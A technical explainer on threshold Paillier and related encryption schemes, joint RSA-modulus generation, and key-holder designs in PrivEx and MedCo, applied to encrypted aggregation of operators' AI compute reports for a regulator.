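In both schemes, a trusted dealer first creates the key. The dealer picks two safe primes p and q, meaning that (p − 1)/2 and (q − 1)/2 are also prime. If p is 7 and q is 11, these halves are 3 and 5. Among squares modulo 77² = 5,929, exponents repeat every 77 × 3 × 5 = 1,155, so the dealer chooses a line modulo 1,155 whose value at 0 is 540. If the slope is 100, the line's values at 1, 2 and 3 are the key shares, which are 640 for the regulator, 740 for the auditor and 840 for the operator.

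If the auditor is away again, the Lagrange weights for the regulator and the operator, at positions 1 and 3, are 3/2 and −1/2. In the ElGamal example, the guardians could turn these fractions into whole numbers because everybody knew that exponents wrapped around at 11. With Paillier, the wrap-around point, here 1,155, has to stay secret. Someone who learned it could divide it by 77 to get 15, then multiply by 4 to get 60, which is (p − 1)(q − 1). That gives p + q = 77 + 1 − 60 = 18, and the only two numbers with sum 18 and product 77 are 7 and 11.

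Without knowing the wrap-around point, raising a number to the power 3/2 means finding a square root modulo N², which is as hard as factoring N. The cryptographer Victor Shoup had met the same problem when splitting keys for RSA signatures, and both Paillier schemes use his solution. They multiply every weight by Δ = n!, where n is the number of key-holders, which clears the fractions because each denominator divides n!. For three key-holders, Δ is 6 and the weights become 9 and −3.

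Decryption in Damgård and Jurik's version then goes as follows:

1. Each key-holder i raises the ciphertext to the power 2Δs_i, where s_i is its key share. The regulator computes 1,504^(12 × 640), which leaves 2,465. The operator computes 1,504^(12 × 840), which leaves 3,235.
2. Anyone can combine these partial decryptions by raising each to twice its whole-number weight and multiplying the results. Here 2,465^18 × 3,235^(−6) leaves 1,233.
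3. This equals c^(4Δ²d), which is 1 + 4Δ² × total × N. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 77 gives 16.
4. Dividing 16 by 4Δ² = 144 modulo 77 gives 60, because 144 × 60 leaves 16.

The unwanted factor ends up multiplying the total, where it can be divided out safely because N is public. The 2s in the exponents keep the calculation among squares, and the extra Δ in the first step is for the security proof.

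### Catching a false partial decryption

A random partial decryption from a key-holder would almost always be detectable, because the combined result would no longer be 1 more than a multiple of N. But as with ElGamal, a dishonest key-holder could shift the total by a chosen amount, here by multiplying its partial decryption by a power of 1 + N.

Each key-holder therefore attaches a proof much like ElectionGuard's Chaum–Pedersen proof. At setup, the dealer publishes a base v and, for each key-holder, the verification key v^(Δs_i). The proof shows that the partial decryption uses the same secret exponent as the verification key. In the ElGamal version, the key-holder reduces its answer modulo q, which helps hide the share. A Paillier key-holder can't do this because it doesn't know the group's order, so it answers with an unreduced integer. To hide the share, it has to pick its random number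 from an enormous range.

*Tiresias* (Friedman, Marmor and colleagues, 2023) also describes an approach by Baum and colleagues that needs no such proofs. The key-holders recover both the total and the random number inside the encrypted total. Anyone can then encrypt the announced total with that number and check that the result matches the encrypted total. A false total would fail this check, but nobody could tell which key-holder was responsible. That seems a bad trade for a regulator, an auditor and a cloud company, who would each have reasons to blame the others.

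The security proofs for both threshold versions of Paillier, like ElectionGuard's, assume that the attacker picks its targets before the key exists. A foreign intelligence service would more likely wait to see who holds the shares and then target the weakest holders. *Adaptive Security in the Threshold Setting* (2001) gives a version of threshold Paillier that stays secure against an attacker who chooses targets while the protocol is running.

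### Packing many figures into one ciphertext

A 3,072-bit N gives 768-byte ciphertexts, and each can encrypt a number almost 3,072 bits long. The four operators' total is only 17 bits long in units of 10^21 FLOP. In single FLOP it would be 86 bits long, which still fits easily but makes ElGamal's search impractical.

Operators can use the spare room to break down their compute, using a method Fouque and colleagues describe for elections with several candidates. A vote for the first candidate counts as 1, a vote for the second as 2^k and a vote for the third as 2^(2k), where 2^k exceeds the number of voters, so the encrypted sum holds each candidate's tally in its own block of bits. In the same way, one 3,072-bit plaintext has room for 47 figures of 64 bits, for example one per region or chip type, and the key-holders recover all 47 totals with a single decryption.

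Each slot has to be wide enough for the sum, or the sum will overflow into the next slot. Suppose the first digit of each toy report is compute in Europe and the second is compute in Asia. A's 41 then means 4 and 1, and B's 19 means 1 and 9. The totals should be 5 and 10, but the reports add up to 60, which reads as 6 and 0.

Honest figures fit easily in 64-bit slots, but a dishonest operator could deliberately overfill one and corrupt its neighbor, so every slot needs its own range proof. Damgård and Jurik provide the proof needed, which shows that a ciphertext hides one of two permitted values. At this size it takes about 1.6 kilobytes. Proving a single figure digit by digit, as in the ElGamal version, would make a report of about 40 kilobytes, and 47 such figures would take about 1.9 megabytes. The proofs would be far larger than the ciphertext that packing was meant to reduce.

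Packing also reveals more. If Operator D is the only one with data centers in a region, that region's total is D's own figure, and an honest quorum would publish it without breaking any rule.

Damgård and Jurik's generalization makes even more room by working modulo N³ or higher powers of N. Modulo N³, a ciphertext grows to 1,152 bytes but holds 95 figures of 64 bits. The dealer has to fix the highest power when creating d.

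### Tiresias and the end of the trusted dealer

Damgård and Jurik accept a dealer who sets up the keys once and then deletes the secrets, though they note that the key-holders could also generate the key jointly. Friedman and colleagues object that a dealer brings back the single point of trust that splitting the key was meant to remove. Key-holders can now generate the modulus N jointly, for instance with the Diogenes protocol. But the primes they produce are not safe primes, and the usual proof of correct partial decryption relied on safe primes.

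Without safe primes, there may be numbers other than 1 whose third or fifth power, say, is 1. A key-holder could multiply its partial decryption by a number whose cube is 1, and the check would not detect the error when the challenge was a multiple of 3, which happens one time in three.

Earlier designs dealt with this in several ways, and Friedman and colleagues find a drawback in each:

- Algesheimer, Camenisch and Shoup designed a protocol for making safe primes jointly, but nobody has ever implemented it.
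- Damgård and Koprowski kept the fast proof and relied on new assumptions that few people had studied.
- Fouque and Stern needed primes that are slower to make, and a proof with 64 large exponentiations.
- Hazay and colleagues used a proof that catches a cheat only half the time, so the key-holder has to repeat it 128 times.

*Tiresias* keeps the fast proof, with two large exponentiations, and shows that cheating is about as hard as factoring N. In the toy system, 23³ leaves 1 modulo 77. Anyone who found 23 could subtract 1 and factor N, because 22 and 77 share the factor 11. So a key-holder who can't factor N can't find a number to cheat with.

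Sharing d without a dealer is also harder because nobody knows the wrap-around point, so the shares have to be ordinary whole numbers, which can leak information about the secret. In the first toy example of secret sharing, the line was 42 + 17x. Without wrapping, its height at 2 is 76, which is even because 42 is even, whatever the slope. The second key-holder would therefore learn whether the secret was odd. *Tiresias* avoids this by sharing Δ times the secret, which is always a multiple of 2, and by using very large random slopes. This makes the shares long, and refreshing them later also takes more care than with ElGamal.

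Friedman and colleagues timed their program with a 2,048-bit N, on a rented Amazon server with 96 virtual processors. About two-thirds of the participants had to cooperate. The times are for one ciphertext:

| Participants | Key share | Proof | Making a partial decryption and proof | Checking proofs and combining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 537 bytes | 1.6 kB | 0.15 s | 0.09 s |
| 100 | 666 bytes | 1.7 kB | 0.19 s | 0.26 s |
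| 1,000 | 2,492 bytes | 3.5 kB | 0.79 s | 9.7 s |

The shares grow at 1,000 participants mainly because Δ = 1,000! is over 8,500 bits long. With a handful of key-holders, Δ is tiny and adds little to their size. A 3,072-bit N would make each step about 3.4 times slower, but ten key-holders could still decrypt a compute total with about a second of computation.

The program can also prove many partial decryptions correct at once. In batches of 1,000 ciphertexts, it completes about 50 decryptions per second with 100 participants and 3.6 per second with 1,000 participants. Batching would help a busy service, but not a regulator that decrypts one total per quarter.

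Systems that use threshold Paillier don't always include all the available protections. Breuer, Wetzel and colleagues (2020), in *A Privacy-Preserving Protocol for the Kidney Exchange Problem*, match kidney patients with other patients' donors while keeping everyone's medical data encrypted. Each patient-donor pair holds a share of the key. Their protocol assumes that participants may snoop but will follow the rules, which would not be a safe assumption about operators with something to hide. Dewangan and Msahli (2026), in *A Threshold Homomorphic Blockchain Architecture for Secure and Scalable IoT Sensor Data*, add up encrypted sensor readings on a blockchain, which serves as the bulletin board. They make proofs about the submitted ciphertexts optional because the weakest sensors can't compute them, but cloud companies would have enough computing power to do so.

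### Costs compared with exponential ElGamal

Damgård and Jurik count about one and a half multiplications per bit of an exponent. This gives a rough comparison of Paillier with a 3,072-bit N and ElGamal with a prime of the same length and the 256-bit exponents ElectionGuard uses. Paillier works modulo N², so its numbers are twice as long and each multiplication takes about four times as much computation. Its exponents are also much longer.

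| | Exponential ElGamal | Threshold Paillier |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext | 768 bytes | 768 bytes |
| Relative work to encrypt | 1 | About 24 |
| Relative work for a partial decryption | 1 | About 100 |
| Finding the total | Search, practical up to about 2^32 | One subtraction and two divisions |
| 64-bit figures per ciphertext | None, in practice | 47 |
| Creating the key without a dealer | Quick ceremony | Joint creation of N, much slower |

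An operator can speed up encryption by computing the mask r^N in advance, which leaves only a couple of multiplications once the figure is ready. ElGamal can also run on elliptic curves, which shrinks a ciphertext to about 64 bytes.

These differences in speed don't matter for four reports a quarter. The bigger difference is in setup. ElGamal's key-holders need only agree on public numbers and run a short ceremony, while Paillier's have to create a number that none of them can factor. In return, Paillier's key-holders avoid a search that takes a fraction of a second for totals of this size. Even for a 47-part breakdown, an operator could post 47 ElGamal ciphertexts, about 36 kilobytes in all, and the key-holders could run 47 short searches. Paillier is the better choice if the totals are too large to search for, or if the system has to decrypt a great many of them.

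### What a split key adds in messages and delay

Key-holders need time to send each other messages and wait for replies, as well as time to compute. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation*, from September 2026, compares a single Paillier decryptor with a split key in a setting similar to compute reporting. Three independently owned plants make liquid oxygen, nitrogen and argon for the same customers. They could save money by moving production to wherever electricity is cheap, but they don't want to show one another their schedules, so a coordinator works from the sum of their planned shipments.

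With a single decryptor, the plants send their ciphertexts to the coordinator, which passes the encrypted sum to the decryptor and gets the answer back. With a split key, the coordinator exchanges a pair of messages with every key-holder in the quorum. The study also counts Shamir sharing of the figures themselves, and neighbor masking, in which each pair of plants agrees on a random number that one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. The same formulas give the count for four operators with a 2-of-3 key:

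| Method | Stages | Messages for P participants | Three plants | Four operators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor masking | 1 | P | 3 | 4 |
| Paillier, one decryptor | 3 | P + 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Paillier, key split with quorum τ | 3 | P + 2τ | 9 | 8 |
| Shamir sharing of figures | 3 | 2P(P − 1) + P | 15 | 28 |

The message count for the plants assumes that all three must help decrypt. Splitting the key adds four messages for the plants, or two for the compute total, and no extra stage. Any added delay therefore comes from waiting for the slowest key-holder instead of a single decryptor. These counts exclude setup, where the study assumes that a trusted authority creates the key and distributes the shares.

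The study ultimately used neighbor masking because its plants add up figures repeatedly while negotiating a schedule. On one simulated day they needed 30 rounds of two additions each, so a split key would have required 240 more messages than a single decryptor. In a 31-day simulation with synthetic data, coordination cut the plants' combined costs by 19.77%, and the result was within 3.08% of what a central planner with full information achieved.

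Saving messages matters much less for a quarterly total, and masking has a serious weakness when operators are unwilling. If Operator D sends nothing, the random numbers it shares with the others don't cancel, and the sum is useless until the others remove them. With encrypted reports, the regulator can still add the other three and see on the bulletin board who is missing. But masking protects individual reports better than a 2-of-3 key. Any two key-holders can open D's report, while uncovering D's figure under masking would require all three other operators to collude, and they could get it anyway by subtracting their own figures from the total.

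## Diogenes and the making of a Paillier modulus nobody can factor

A dealer who creates a Paillier key can decrypt everything alone. In the toy system, the dealer could use the secret exponent λ to read Operator A's 41 as easily as the total of 60. The dealer can promise to delete the two primes but can't prove that no copy survives, and anyone with a copy could decrypt every report encrypted under that key.

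Exponential ElGamal needs no dealer, because the sum of the guardians' random numbers works as a private key. Paillier needs two large primes, and random numbers are rarely prime, so its key-holders have to search for them without seeing either one.

### Multiplying and testing hidden numbers

Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published a practical method in 1997, and a journal version, *Efficient generation of shared RSA keys*, followed in 2001. They designed it for RSA, which uses the same kind of modulus as Paillier. Each participant contributes a random piece of p and a random piece of q. The participants discard candidates with small factors, multiply p by q without revealing either, and test whether the product N has exactly two prime factors. If it doesn't, they start again.

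Suppose the regulator's pieces are 3 and 3, the auditor's 4 and 4, and the operator's 0 and 4. Then p is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 and q is 3 + 4 + 4 = 11, but nobody knows either sum. To multiply them, each participant hides each of its pieces in a line, as in Shamir's method, and sends the others their heights. Each participant then adds the heights it holds for p and, separately, those for q. If the combined lines are 7 + 13x and 11 + 10x, the regulator gets 20 and 21, the auditor 33 and 31, and the operator 46 and 41.

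Each participant now multiplies its two numbers modulo 97. The three products lie on a parabola whose value at x = 0 is 7 × 11. An observer who saw these products could try to split the parabola back into its two lines, so before publishing, the participants add masks from a second, jointly made parabola that is 0 at x = 0. With masks of 15, 40 and 75, they publish 47, 93 and 21. Anyone can then compute 3 × 47 − 3 × 93 + 21 = −117, which is 77 modulo 97.

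The test uses the fact that (p − 1)(q − 1) equals N − p − q + 1, so each participant holds a piece of that value. They agree on a base, say 2. The regulator publishes 2^(77 − 3 − 3 + 1), the auditor 2^(4 + 4) and the operator 2^(0 + 4), all modulo 77. If p and q are prime, the regulator's number must equal the product of the other two modulo 77, and here both are 15.

A few bad candidates also pass. If the hidden numbers were 7 and 15, N would be 105, and it would pass with every base that shares no factor with 105. Boneh and Franklin's full test divides the exponents by 4 and accepts only a combined result of 1 or −1. With base 2, the result for 105 is 92, so it fails. The participants repeat the test with many bases, because a bad candidate can pass a single round up to half the time, and they add a separate check for rare exceptions.

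The participants still need shares of the decryption exponent. The regulator's 72, the auditor's −8 and the operator's −4 add up to 60. The inverse of 60 modulo 77 is 9, and 60 times 9 is 540, the exponent the dealer chose earlier. With further protected multiplications, the participants can get shares of such an exponent without revealing the 60.

### The cost of searching blind

For a 2,048-bit N, the primes p and q are each 1,024 bits long, and about one in 355 odd numbers of that length is prime. Someone making a key alone can test p and q separately, which takes about 710 tries. But the joint test works only on the product, so p and q must both be prime in the same try, which happens for about one in 126,000 pairs of odd candidates.

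*Multiparty Generation of an RSA Modulus* (Chen, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) cuts this to about 3,607 tries by constructing candidates that cannot have small factors. The participants choose a nonzero remainder for each small prime and build the candidate from those remainders. For example, the only number below 105 that leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7 is 17. They can also multiply p and q one remainder at a time, which replaces one huge protected multiplication with many small ones.

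Their calculations show that protection against cheats costs far more than the search itself. The traffic figures are per participant:

| Length of N | Expected tries | 2 participants, honest | 16 participants, honest | 2 participants, cheating possible | 16 participants, cheating possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 bits | 3,607 | 13 MB | 198 MB | 27 GB | 2.5 TB |
| 3,072 bits | 7,251 | 41 MB | 609 MB | 57 GB | 5.3 TB |
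| 4,096 bits | 11,832 | 91 MB | 1.4 GB | 97 GB | 9.1 TB |

Almost all the extra traffic comes from checking the one successful candidate, which has to stay secret. When a candidate fails, the participants reveal their pieces and check one another's work.

Joint generation of a modulus was already feasible on 1990s hardware if every party followed the protocol. *Experimenting with Shared Generation of RSA keys* (Malkin, Wu and Boneh, 1999) reported generating a 1,024-bit modulus on three 333 MHz machines in under 91 seconds on average. With servers spread across the United States, it took under six minutes.

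### A ceremony for a thousand participants

Diogenes came out of a plan to improve the random numbers that the Ethereum blockchain uses, for instance to choose who adds the next block. ZenGo, a wallet company that reviewed the protocol, says it was meant to make a modulus, N, for a verifiable delay function. Such a function takes a known minimum time to compute, here because it requires squaring a number modulo N over and over. Anyone who knew the factors of N could get the answer early. The designers wanted about a thousand people to make N together, so that a single honest participant would be enough to keep the factors secret.

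The multiplication step uses threshold homomorphic encryption. Each participant encrypts its piece of p, and a coordinator adds the ciphertexts to get an encryption of p. Each participant multiplies that by its own piece of q, the coordinator adds the results, and the participants jointly decrypt pq. Chen, Hazay and colleagues chose a lattice-based scheme. They rejected Paillier as a "circular choice" and ElGamal because the final search would take too long. The coordinator handles only public data, so outsiders can check its work.

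The published version of *Diogenes* (Chen, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) reports tests with 2 to 4,000 participants. With 1,000 participants, generating a 2,048-bit modulus took under 6 minutes if everyone followed the rules and under 25 minutes with protection against any number of cheating participants. If a cheating participant makes the protocol stop, the others can identify it, so they could expel an operator that was trying to delay reporting.

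An earlier version aimed for less than 100 MB of traffic per participant but needed 200 MB. In a 2020 talk, *Scalable RSA Modulus Generation with Dishonest Majority*, Megan Chen described a trial with about 25 people using their own computers. The basic protocol worked, but the version that protects against cheating did not finish.

Nine outside cryptographers then spent four months reviewing the design and found a much worse problem. *The Red Wedding* (David, Drake and colleagues, 2021) explains that two shortcuts were dangerous in combination. The participants packed pieces of many candidates into the slots of one ciphertext, and they revealed the secrets behind the candidates that failed. All the slots in a ciphertext shared some randomness. Once more than half of them had been revealed, anyone with the ceremony's transcript, even someone who hadn't taken part, could solve for that randomness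 and read the remaining slots, including the pieces of the successful p and q.

The designers revised the paper four times during the review. But Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues write in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that Ethereum's researchers abandoned the RSA approach after the attack. A similar mistake in a system for totaling compute figures could let anyone who had saved the transcript and the bulletin board read every past report.

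A handful of key-holders would not need most of what Diogenes offers. Any quorum can reconstruct the decryption exponent and use it to factor N, so the ceremony only has to withstand groups too small to decrypt. With a 2-of-3 key, that means one dishonest key-holder. Damgård and Mikkelsen designed a protocol for this case in 2010. Chen, Cohen and colleagues note that it takes hundreds of rounds of messages, but the delay would hardly matter for a ceremony held once every few years. Diogenes' stronger protection is worthwhile if all the key-holders must cooperate to decrypt.

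### BitForge and badly formed moduli

In August 2023, the digital-asset company Fireblocks disclosed a flaw called BitForge in cryptocurrency wallets that split their signing keys. In these wallets, each key-holder makes its own Paillier modulus and sends it to the others, who use it in calculations involving their own key shares. Two popular protocols, GG18 and GG20, did not require anyone to check that the modulus was a product of two large primes. Fireblocks' *GG18 and GG20 Paillier Key Vulnerability Technical Report* reports more than 10 vulnerable wallets and libraries, including Binance's custody service.

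A dishonest key-holder could choose a modulus with many small factors. The replies it received would then reveal another party's secret share modulo each factor, and enough of these remainders determine the whole share. Bitizen, a wallet developer, describes an attack with 16-bit factors. Sixteen remainders of that size are enough for a 256-bit secret, which fits the warning in GitLab's *GMS-2023-2159* (2023), a security advisory for one widely used library, that an attacker could steal the shares in as few as sixteen signing attempts.

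The company behind the bitcoin bridge tBTC had four wallets with 100 key-holders each when it learned of the flaw. Threshold Network's *BitForge and TSShock* describes how its engineers searched the existing moduli for small factors by brute force while they added the missing proofs to the software. Trial division finds 16-bit factors immediately, but it can't rule out every small factor as defined in Fireblocks' *Vulnerability Report* (2023), which sets the limit at 100 bits.

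Bitizen names two zero-knowledge proofs that prevent the attack. One shows that N is a product of exactly two primes, each leaving a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. For N = 77, if any number that shares no factor with 77 is multiplied by 1, −1, 2 and −2, exactly one of the results is a square modulo 77. If the number is 5, the square is −10, which is equivalent to 67 modulo 77, because 12² = 144 also leaves a remainder of 67. Someone who knows the factors of N can always find the square root. If N had three different prime factors, none of the four results would be a square for at least half of all numbers, so a cheat would have almost no chance of passing 80 random challenges. A companion check rules out repeated primes.

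The other proof shows that N has no small factor by showing that N is the product of two hidden numbers, neither much larger than the square root of N. If one of them were small, the other would have to exceed that limit.

A compute system would use one modulus for everyone, so a bad one would endanger every report. If N had only small factors, anyone could factor it and decrypt every report on the bulletin board. A dealer could supply both proofs, but they wouldn't show that the dealer had deleted p and q. After joint generation, nobody knows the factors, so nobody can produce these proofs alone. Operators who didn't take part would instead have to check the ceremony's public record, which Diogenes allows.

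### Class groups, with no factors to hide

Another approach uses a scheme with no secret modulus. Lennart Braun, Ivan Damgård and Claudio Orlandi developed a threshold version of one in *Secure Multiparty Computation from Threshold Encryption Based on Class Groups* (2023). The scheme does arithmetic with expressions of the form ax² + bxy + cy², where a, b and c are whole numbers and the discriminant, b² − 4ac, is fixed. Carl Friedrich Gauss found a rule for combining two such expressions into a third.

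Many of these expressions are equivalent, and the classes of equivalent expressions form the group. For a discriminant of −23 there are three classes, represented by x² + xy + 6y², 2x² + xy + 3y² and 2x² − xy + 3y². For a discriminant of about 1,800 bits, nobody knows a feasible way to count the classes with an ordinary computer. The participants can therefore choose the discriminant in public and still not know where exponents wrap around.

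A ciphertext has the same form as in exponential ElGamal, (g^r, f^m × K^r), but exponents of f are easy to find, as with 1 + N in Paillier. The key-holders can therefore read the total without searching, provided it is smaller than a public prime. With a 256-bit prime, totals can have up to 77 digits. The key ceremony is also much closer to ElectionGuard's, since any sum of random secrets can serve as the secret key. The last participant to contribute can bias the joint public key, but Braun and colleagues prove that this does not weaken the encryption.

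As in threshold Paillier, the scheme's key shares are long whole numbers, and its proofs need extra care. Combining two expressions takes more work than multiplying two numbers of the same length, although the numbers are shorter than Paillier's. A 256-bit limit leaves room for only about four 64-bit figures per ciphertext, compared with 47 in Paillier. Cryptographers have studied the scheme's security assumptions for far less time than factoring, and fewer programs implement it. If the totals are too large for ElGamal, the parties have to weigh these drawbacks against the difficulty of making N jointly.

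## Who holds the key in PrivEx and MedCo

The four operators have to decide who gets the key shares, whichever encryption scheme they use. Two research systems for counting across independent organizations distribute them differently. In PrivEx, which counts traffic on the Tor anonymity network, outside servers hold the shares. MedCo counts patients across hospitals, and each hospital can hold a share. Both systems use exponential ElGamal and require every key-holder to take part in each decryption.

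### Counting visits on Tor

Tor hides who is visiting a website by passing traffic through three volunteer-run relays. The last relay sees the destination but not the visitor. Researchers wanted to know how many people used Tor to reach censored websites, but readable counts could endanger those people. Someone watching traffic enter Tor could compare its timing with the counts and work out who had visited what.

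Elahi, Danezis and Goldberg (2014), in *PrivEx*, proposed keeping the counts encrypted from the start. Their distributed-decryption version works in periods of one hour:

1. Several tally key servers, which carry no Tor traffic, each pick a new private key. They post the matching public keys on a bulletin board, with proofs that they know the private keys.
2. Each relay checks the proofs and multiplies the public keys together to get the joint public key. For every website on a list, it encrypts a random amount of noise, then deletes the noise and the random number it used to encrypt it. The ciphertext becomes that website's counter.
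3. When somebody visits a listed website, the relay multiplies the counter by an encryption of 1. The relay can't read its own counters.
4. At the end of the hour, each relay posts a commitment to its counters. It posts the counters themselves only when all the commitments are in, so no relay can base its counters on another's.
5. Each server checks the counters against the commitments and combines them. It then posts a partial decryption for each website with a Chaum–Pedersen proof. Anyone can put the partial decryptions together and search for the totals.

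The noise provides differential privacy, meaning the published total looks almost the same whether or not any one person is in it. A Tor user normally adds at most six visits to a website's hourly count. Elahi and colleagues calculate that noise with a standard deviation of 240 would hide those six visits well, and that researchers could still learn a site's hourly traffic to within 100 visits by averaging over 126 hours.

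This would not work for compute. The standard deviation of the noise has to be about 40 times the largest possible contribution. If each operator may report up to 100,000 units, that is four million units, while the four operators' total is only 71,650.

Elahi and colleagues timed their program on a desktop computer, simulating 10 servers, 1,000 relays and 1,000 websites. Processing each hour's counts took about 1.7 minutes and, by their calculation, required 703 MiB of traffic. Over 90% of that traffic came from the bulletin board, while each relay sent about 63 KiB. For three key-holders and four operators with one figure each, the same formula gives less than 4 kilobytes, not counting range proofs.

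### When a server fails or receives a court order

If a relay fails, the servers can still add up the other relays' counters. If a server fails, nobody can decrypt that hour's counts. The bulletin board shows which server is missing, and the proofs expose any server that posts a false partial decryption. Elahi and colleagues accept the lost data because they care more about preventing leaks than getting an answer every hour.

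If a key-holder disappears on Tor, the counts are lost permanently because the relays never knew them. Compute operators know their own figures, so they could encrypt them again under a new key. They should then have to prove that the old and new ciphertexts hide the same number, or an operator could change its report while re-encrypting.

A court could order a relay to hand over its counters, but the relay can't decrypt them. The court would need the private keys of all the servers, which is why Elahi and colleagues recommend spreading the servers across different legal jurisdictions. Changing the keys every hour also protects old counters, because a court order can't recover a key that a server has already deleted. A regulator and an auditor in the same country wouldn't have the protection of separate jurisdictions. They could still protect old data by making a new key every quarter and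 deleting the previous one, though this would require four key ceremonies a year.

Neither measure makes the counts accurate. Mani and Sherr (2017) point out in *HisTorε* that a single malicious relay can distort PrivEx's results by any amount. Range proofs would limit the distortion but require more computation and traffic.

### What Tor researchers used instead

PrivEx also has a simpler version without homomorphic encryption. Each relay hides its counts by adding random numbers, which it shares with the servers. At the end of the hour, the servers reveal only the sums of those numbers. In the same simulated network, this version needed under five seconds and about 4 MiB per hour. It suits volunteers with weak machines, but it can't show which server has cheated.

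Jansen and Johnson (2016) built PrivCount, the measurement system in *Safely Measuring Tor*, on this simpler version. They ran it on seven relays with six independent contributors in four countries, and an attacker would have had to compromise all six contributors to break its privacy. They found that about 710,000 people were connected to Tor at any time and that web traffic made up 91% of the data.

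PrivCount has a safeguard that a compute system should copy. Before collection starts, every participant approves a document that lists which groups of relays are large enough to produce a result. The servers do not reveal their sums if too few relays have reported. Without such a rule, a regulator could declare that A, B and C had missed the deadline and ask the key-holders to decrypt a "total" that contained only D's report.

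PrivCount still needs every server to produce a total. Jansen and Johnson suggest running several collections in parallel with different groups of servers, in case one group fails. Mathewson, Wilson-Brown and Johnson (2017) proposed a neater solution for Tor's own software in *Privacy-Preserving Statistics with Privcount in Tor (Shamir version)*. Relays would split their counts with Shamir's method, so that any K of N servers could produce the total. Any K servers could also collude to read a single relay's count, though the noise would still blur it.

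The proposal also limits the damage from false reports by totaling the reports from each of several random subsets of the relays and taking the median total. Four operators could not use this method safely, because anyone could subtract the total for A, B and C from the total for all four and get D's figure.

Tor has not put the proposal into practice. The proposal's official status is "Reserve", and in January 2019 no one was assigned to the ticket for a first version, teor's *PrivCount proof of concept*.

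### A MedCo query from start to finish

The Swiss university EPFL and Lausanne University Hospital developed MedCo. It adapts protocols from *UnLynx* (Froelicher, Egger and colleagues, 2017), a more general system for sharing data without a central authority.

*MedCo* (Raisaro, Troncoso-Pastoriza and colleagues) calls the key-holders "storage and processing units". A hospital can run its own unit or use one owned by a government body or a cloud company, and several hospitals can share a unit. Each unit creates a key pair, and the units combine their public keys into the joint public key.

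Each hospital encrypts the codes for its patients' diagnoses and genetic mutations before storing them in its unit. It also adds fake patients, because someone with access to the unit might otherwise guess what a code means from how often it appears. Each patient has an encrypted flag, which is 1 for real patients and 0 for fake ones.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many melanoma patients have a particular mutation in the BRAF gene, which a drug called vemurafenib can target. The query goes as follows:

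1. The researcher's browser encrypts the codes for melanoma and the mutation under the joint public key. It sends them to one of the units, along with the researcher's own public key.
2. Because ElGamal encrypts the same code differently each time, the units can't yet compare the query with their records. They pass the query around, and each applies its own secret numbers. This turns each code into a fixed disguised form that matches the stored records, and no unit sees the code itself.
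3. Each unit finds the patients who match and multiplies their encrypted flags. The product encrypts the number of real patients, since the fake ones add 0.
4. Depending on the researcher's access rights, the units may add noise to the counts, or shuffle them to hide which hospital each came from.
5. The units re-encrypt the counts so that only the researcher's private key can open them.
6. The researcher decrypts the counts.

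The researcher gets a separate count for each hospital. In a compute system, the key-holders would instead multiply all the reports together before the re-encryption, so the recipient would see only the total.

Raisaro and colleagues tested MedCo on a simulated network of three sites, each with about a million clinical and genetic records from 8,000 cancer patients. The BRAF query matched about 32 patients per site, and adding up their flags took about 30 milliseconds. The ordinary database search took the most time, and re-encrypting the result took negligible time.

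Those timings don't come from working hospitals. Health2030's *MedCo* describes a later project to turn the academic prototype into a tool for the Swiss Personalized Health Network. The company Tune Insight develops and maintains the current version, according to the project's website (MedCo, 2021).

### Re-encrypting a total for one recipient

In PrivEx and ElectionGuard, anyone who sees the partial decryptions can work out the total. MedCo uses a form of re-encryption called key switching to deliver a result to one person without any key-holder seeing it. This would be useful if the operators were willing to show the total to a regulator but not to foreign governments or the public.

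The toy ElGamal system from the key ceremony shows how it works. The combined report there was (8, 9), which hides a total of 6, and the three guardians' original secrets were 3, 5 and 10. Suppose an official at the regulator has the private key 4, so the official's public key is 2^4 = 16. The key-holders start from the pair (1, 9), keeping only the second half of the report, and take turns. Each picks a random number v, then does two things:

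- It multiplies the first half by 2^v and the second half by 16^v, which adds a new mask that the official can remove.
- It divides the second half by 8 raised to its own secret, which removes its part of the old mask.

| Key-holder | Secret | v | Pair afterwards, modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 3 | 2 | (4, 16) |
| Auditor | 5 | 3 | (9, 2) |
| Operator | 10 | 1 | (18, 3) |

The official raises 18 to the power 4, which gives a mask of 4, then divides 3 by 4. The result is 18, or 2^6, so the total is 6. The old mask is never completely removed until the new one is in place. With a 2-of-3 key, two key-holders could do the same using their key shares and Lagrange weights.

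Private delivery makes cheating harder to notice. The key-holders could re-encrypt D's report instead of the total, and outsiders would see only another random-looking pair. Every step should therefore go on the bulletin board with a proof. If the regulator later announces the total, it can add a Chaum–Pedersen proof that it decrypted correctly.

MedCo's basic version leaves out such proofs. It assumes that the units may snoop but will follow the protocol, and Raisaro and colleagues argue that proving every step would usually add too much overhead. That objection doesn't apply to a system that computes only one total per quarter.

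### Outsiders or contributors

The relays in PrivEx cannot control what the servers decrypt. If all the servers colluded, they could read any relay's counters, obscured only by the noise that relay added. Four operators would be in the same position as the relays if a regulator, an auditor and a university held all the key shares.

A MedCo hospital that runs its own unit can veto decryption of its data, because nobody can decrypt it without that unit's private key, even if all the other units collude. A hospital that uses a cloud company's unit gives up this veto and must trust at least one unit in the network to stay honest.

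But the veto applies to every query, so a single unit that goes offline stops the whole network. Losing a private key would be worse, because MedCo keeps its data under a long-lived joint key and the hospitals would have to encrypt their records again.

Hospitals join a network like MedCo because they want answers from it, whereas a compute operator may report only because the law requires it. Requiring every operator's share for decryption would let such an operator block the total every quarter and blame a broken server, which is a strong reason not to require them all.

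If the four operators were the only key-holders and the total were public, a 3-of-4 quorum would give up very little privacy. A, B and C could open D's report, but they could work out D's figure from the total anyway. The lower quorum would also let decryption go ahead if one operator refused to take part. If only the regulator received the total, however, A, B and C couldn't work out D's figure from it, so a 3-of-4 quorum would expose D to a new risk.

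### Committees of decryptors

Systems that collect statistics from phones can't make decryption depend on every contributor, since some phones are always offline. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), a design from Google, gives the key shares to a small committee of "decryptors". The committee creates a joint key before data collection starts and isn't needed again until collection ends. During collection, each phone sends the server a single message whenever it is ready.

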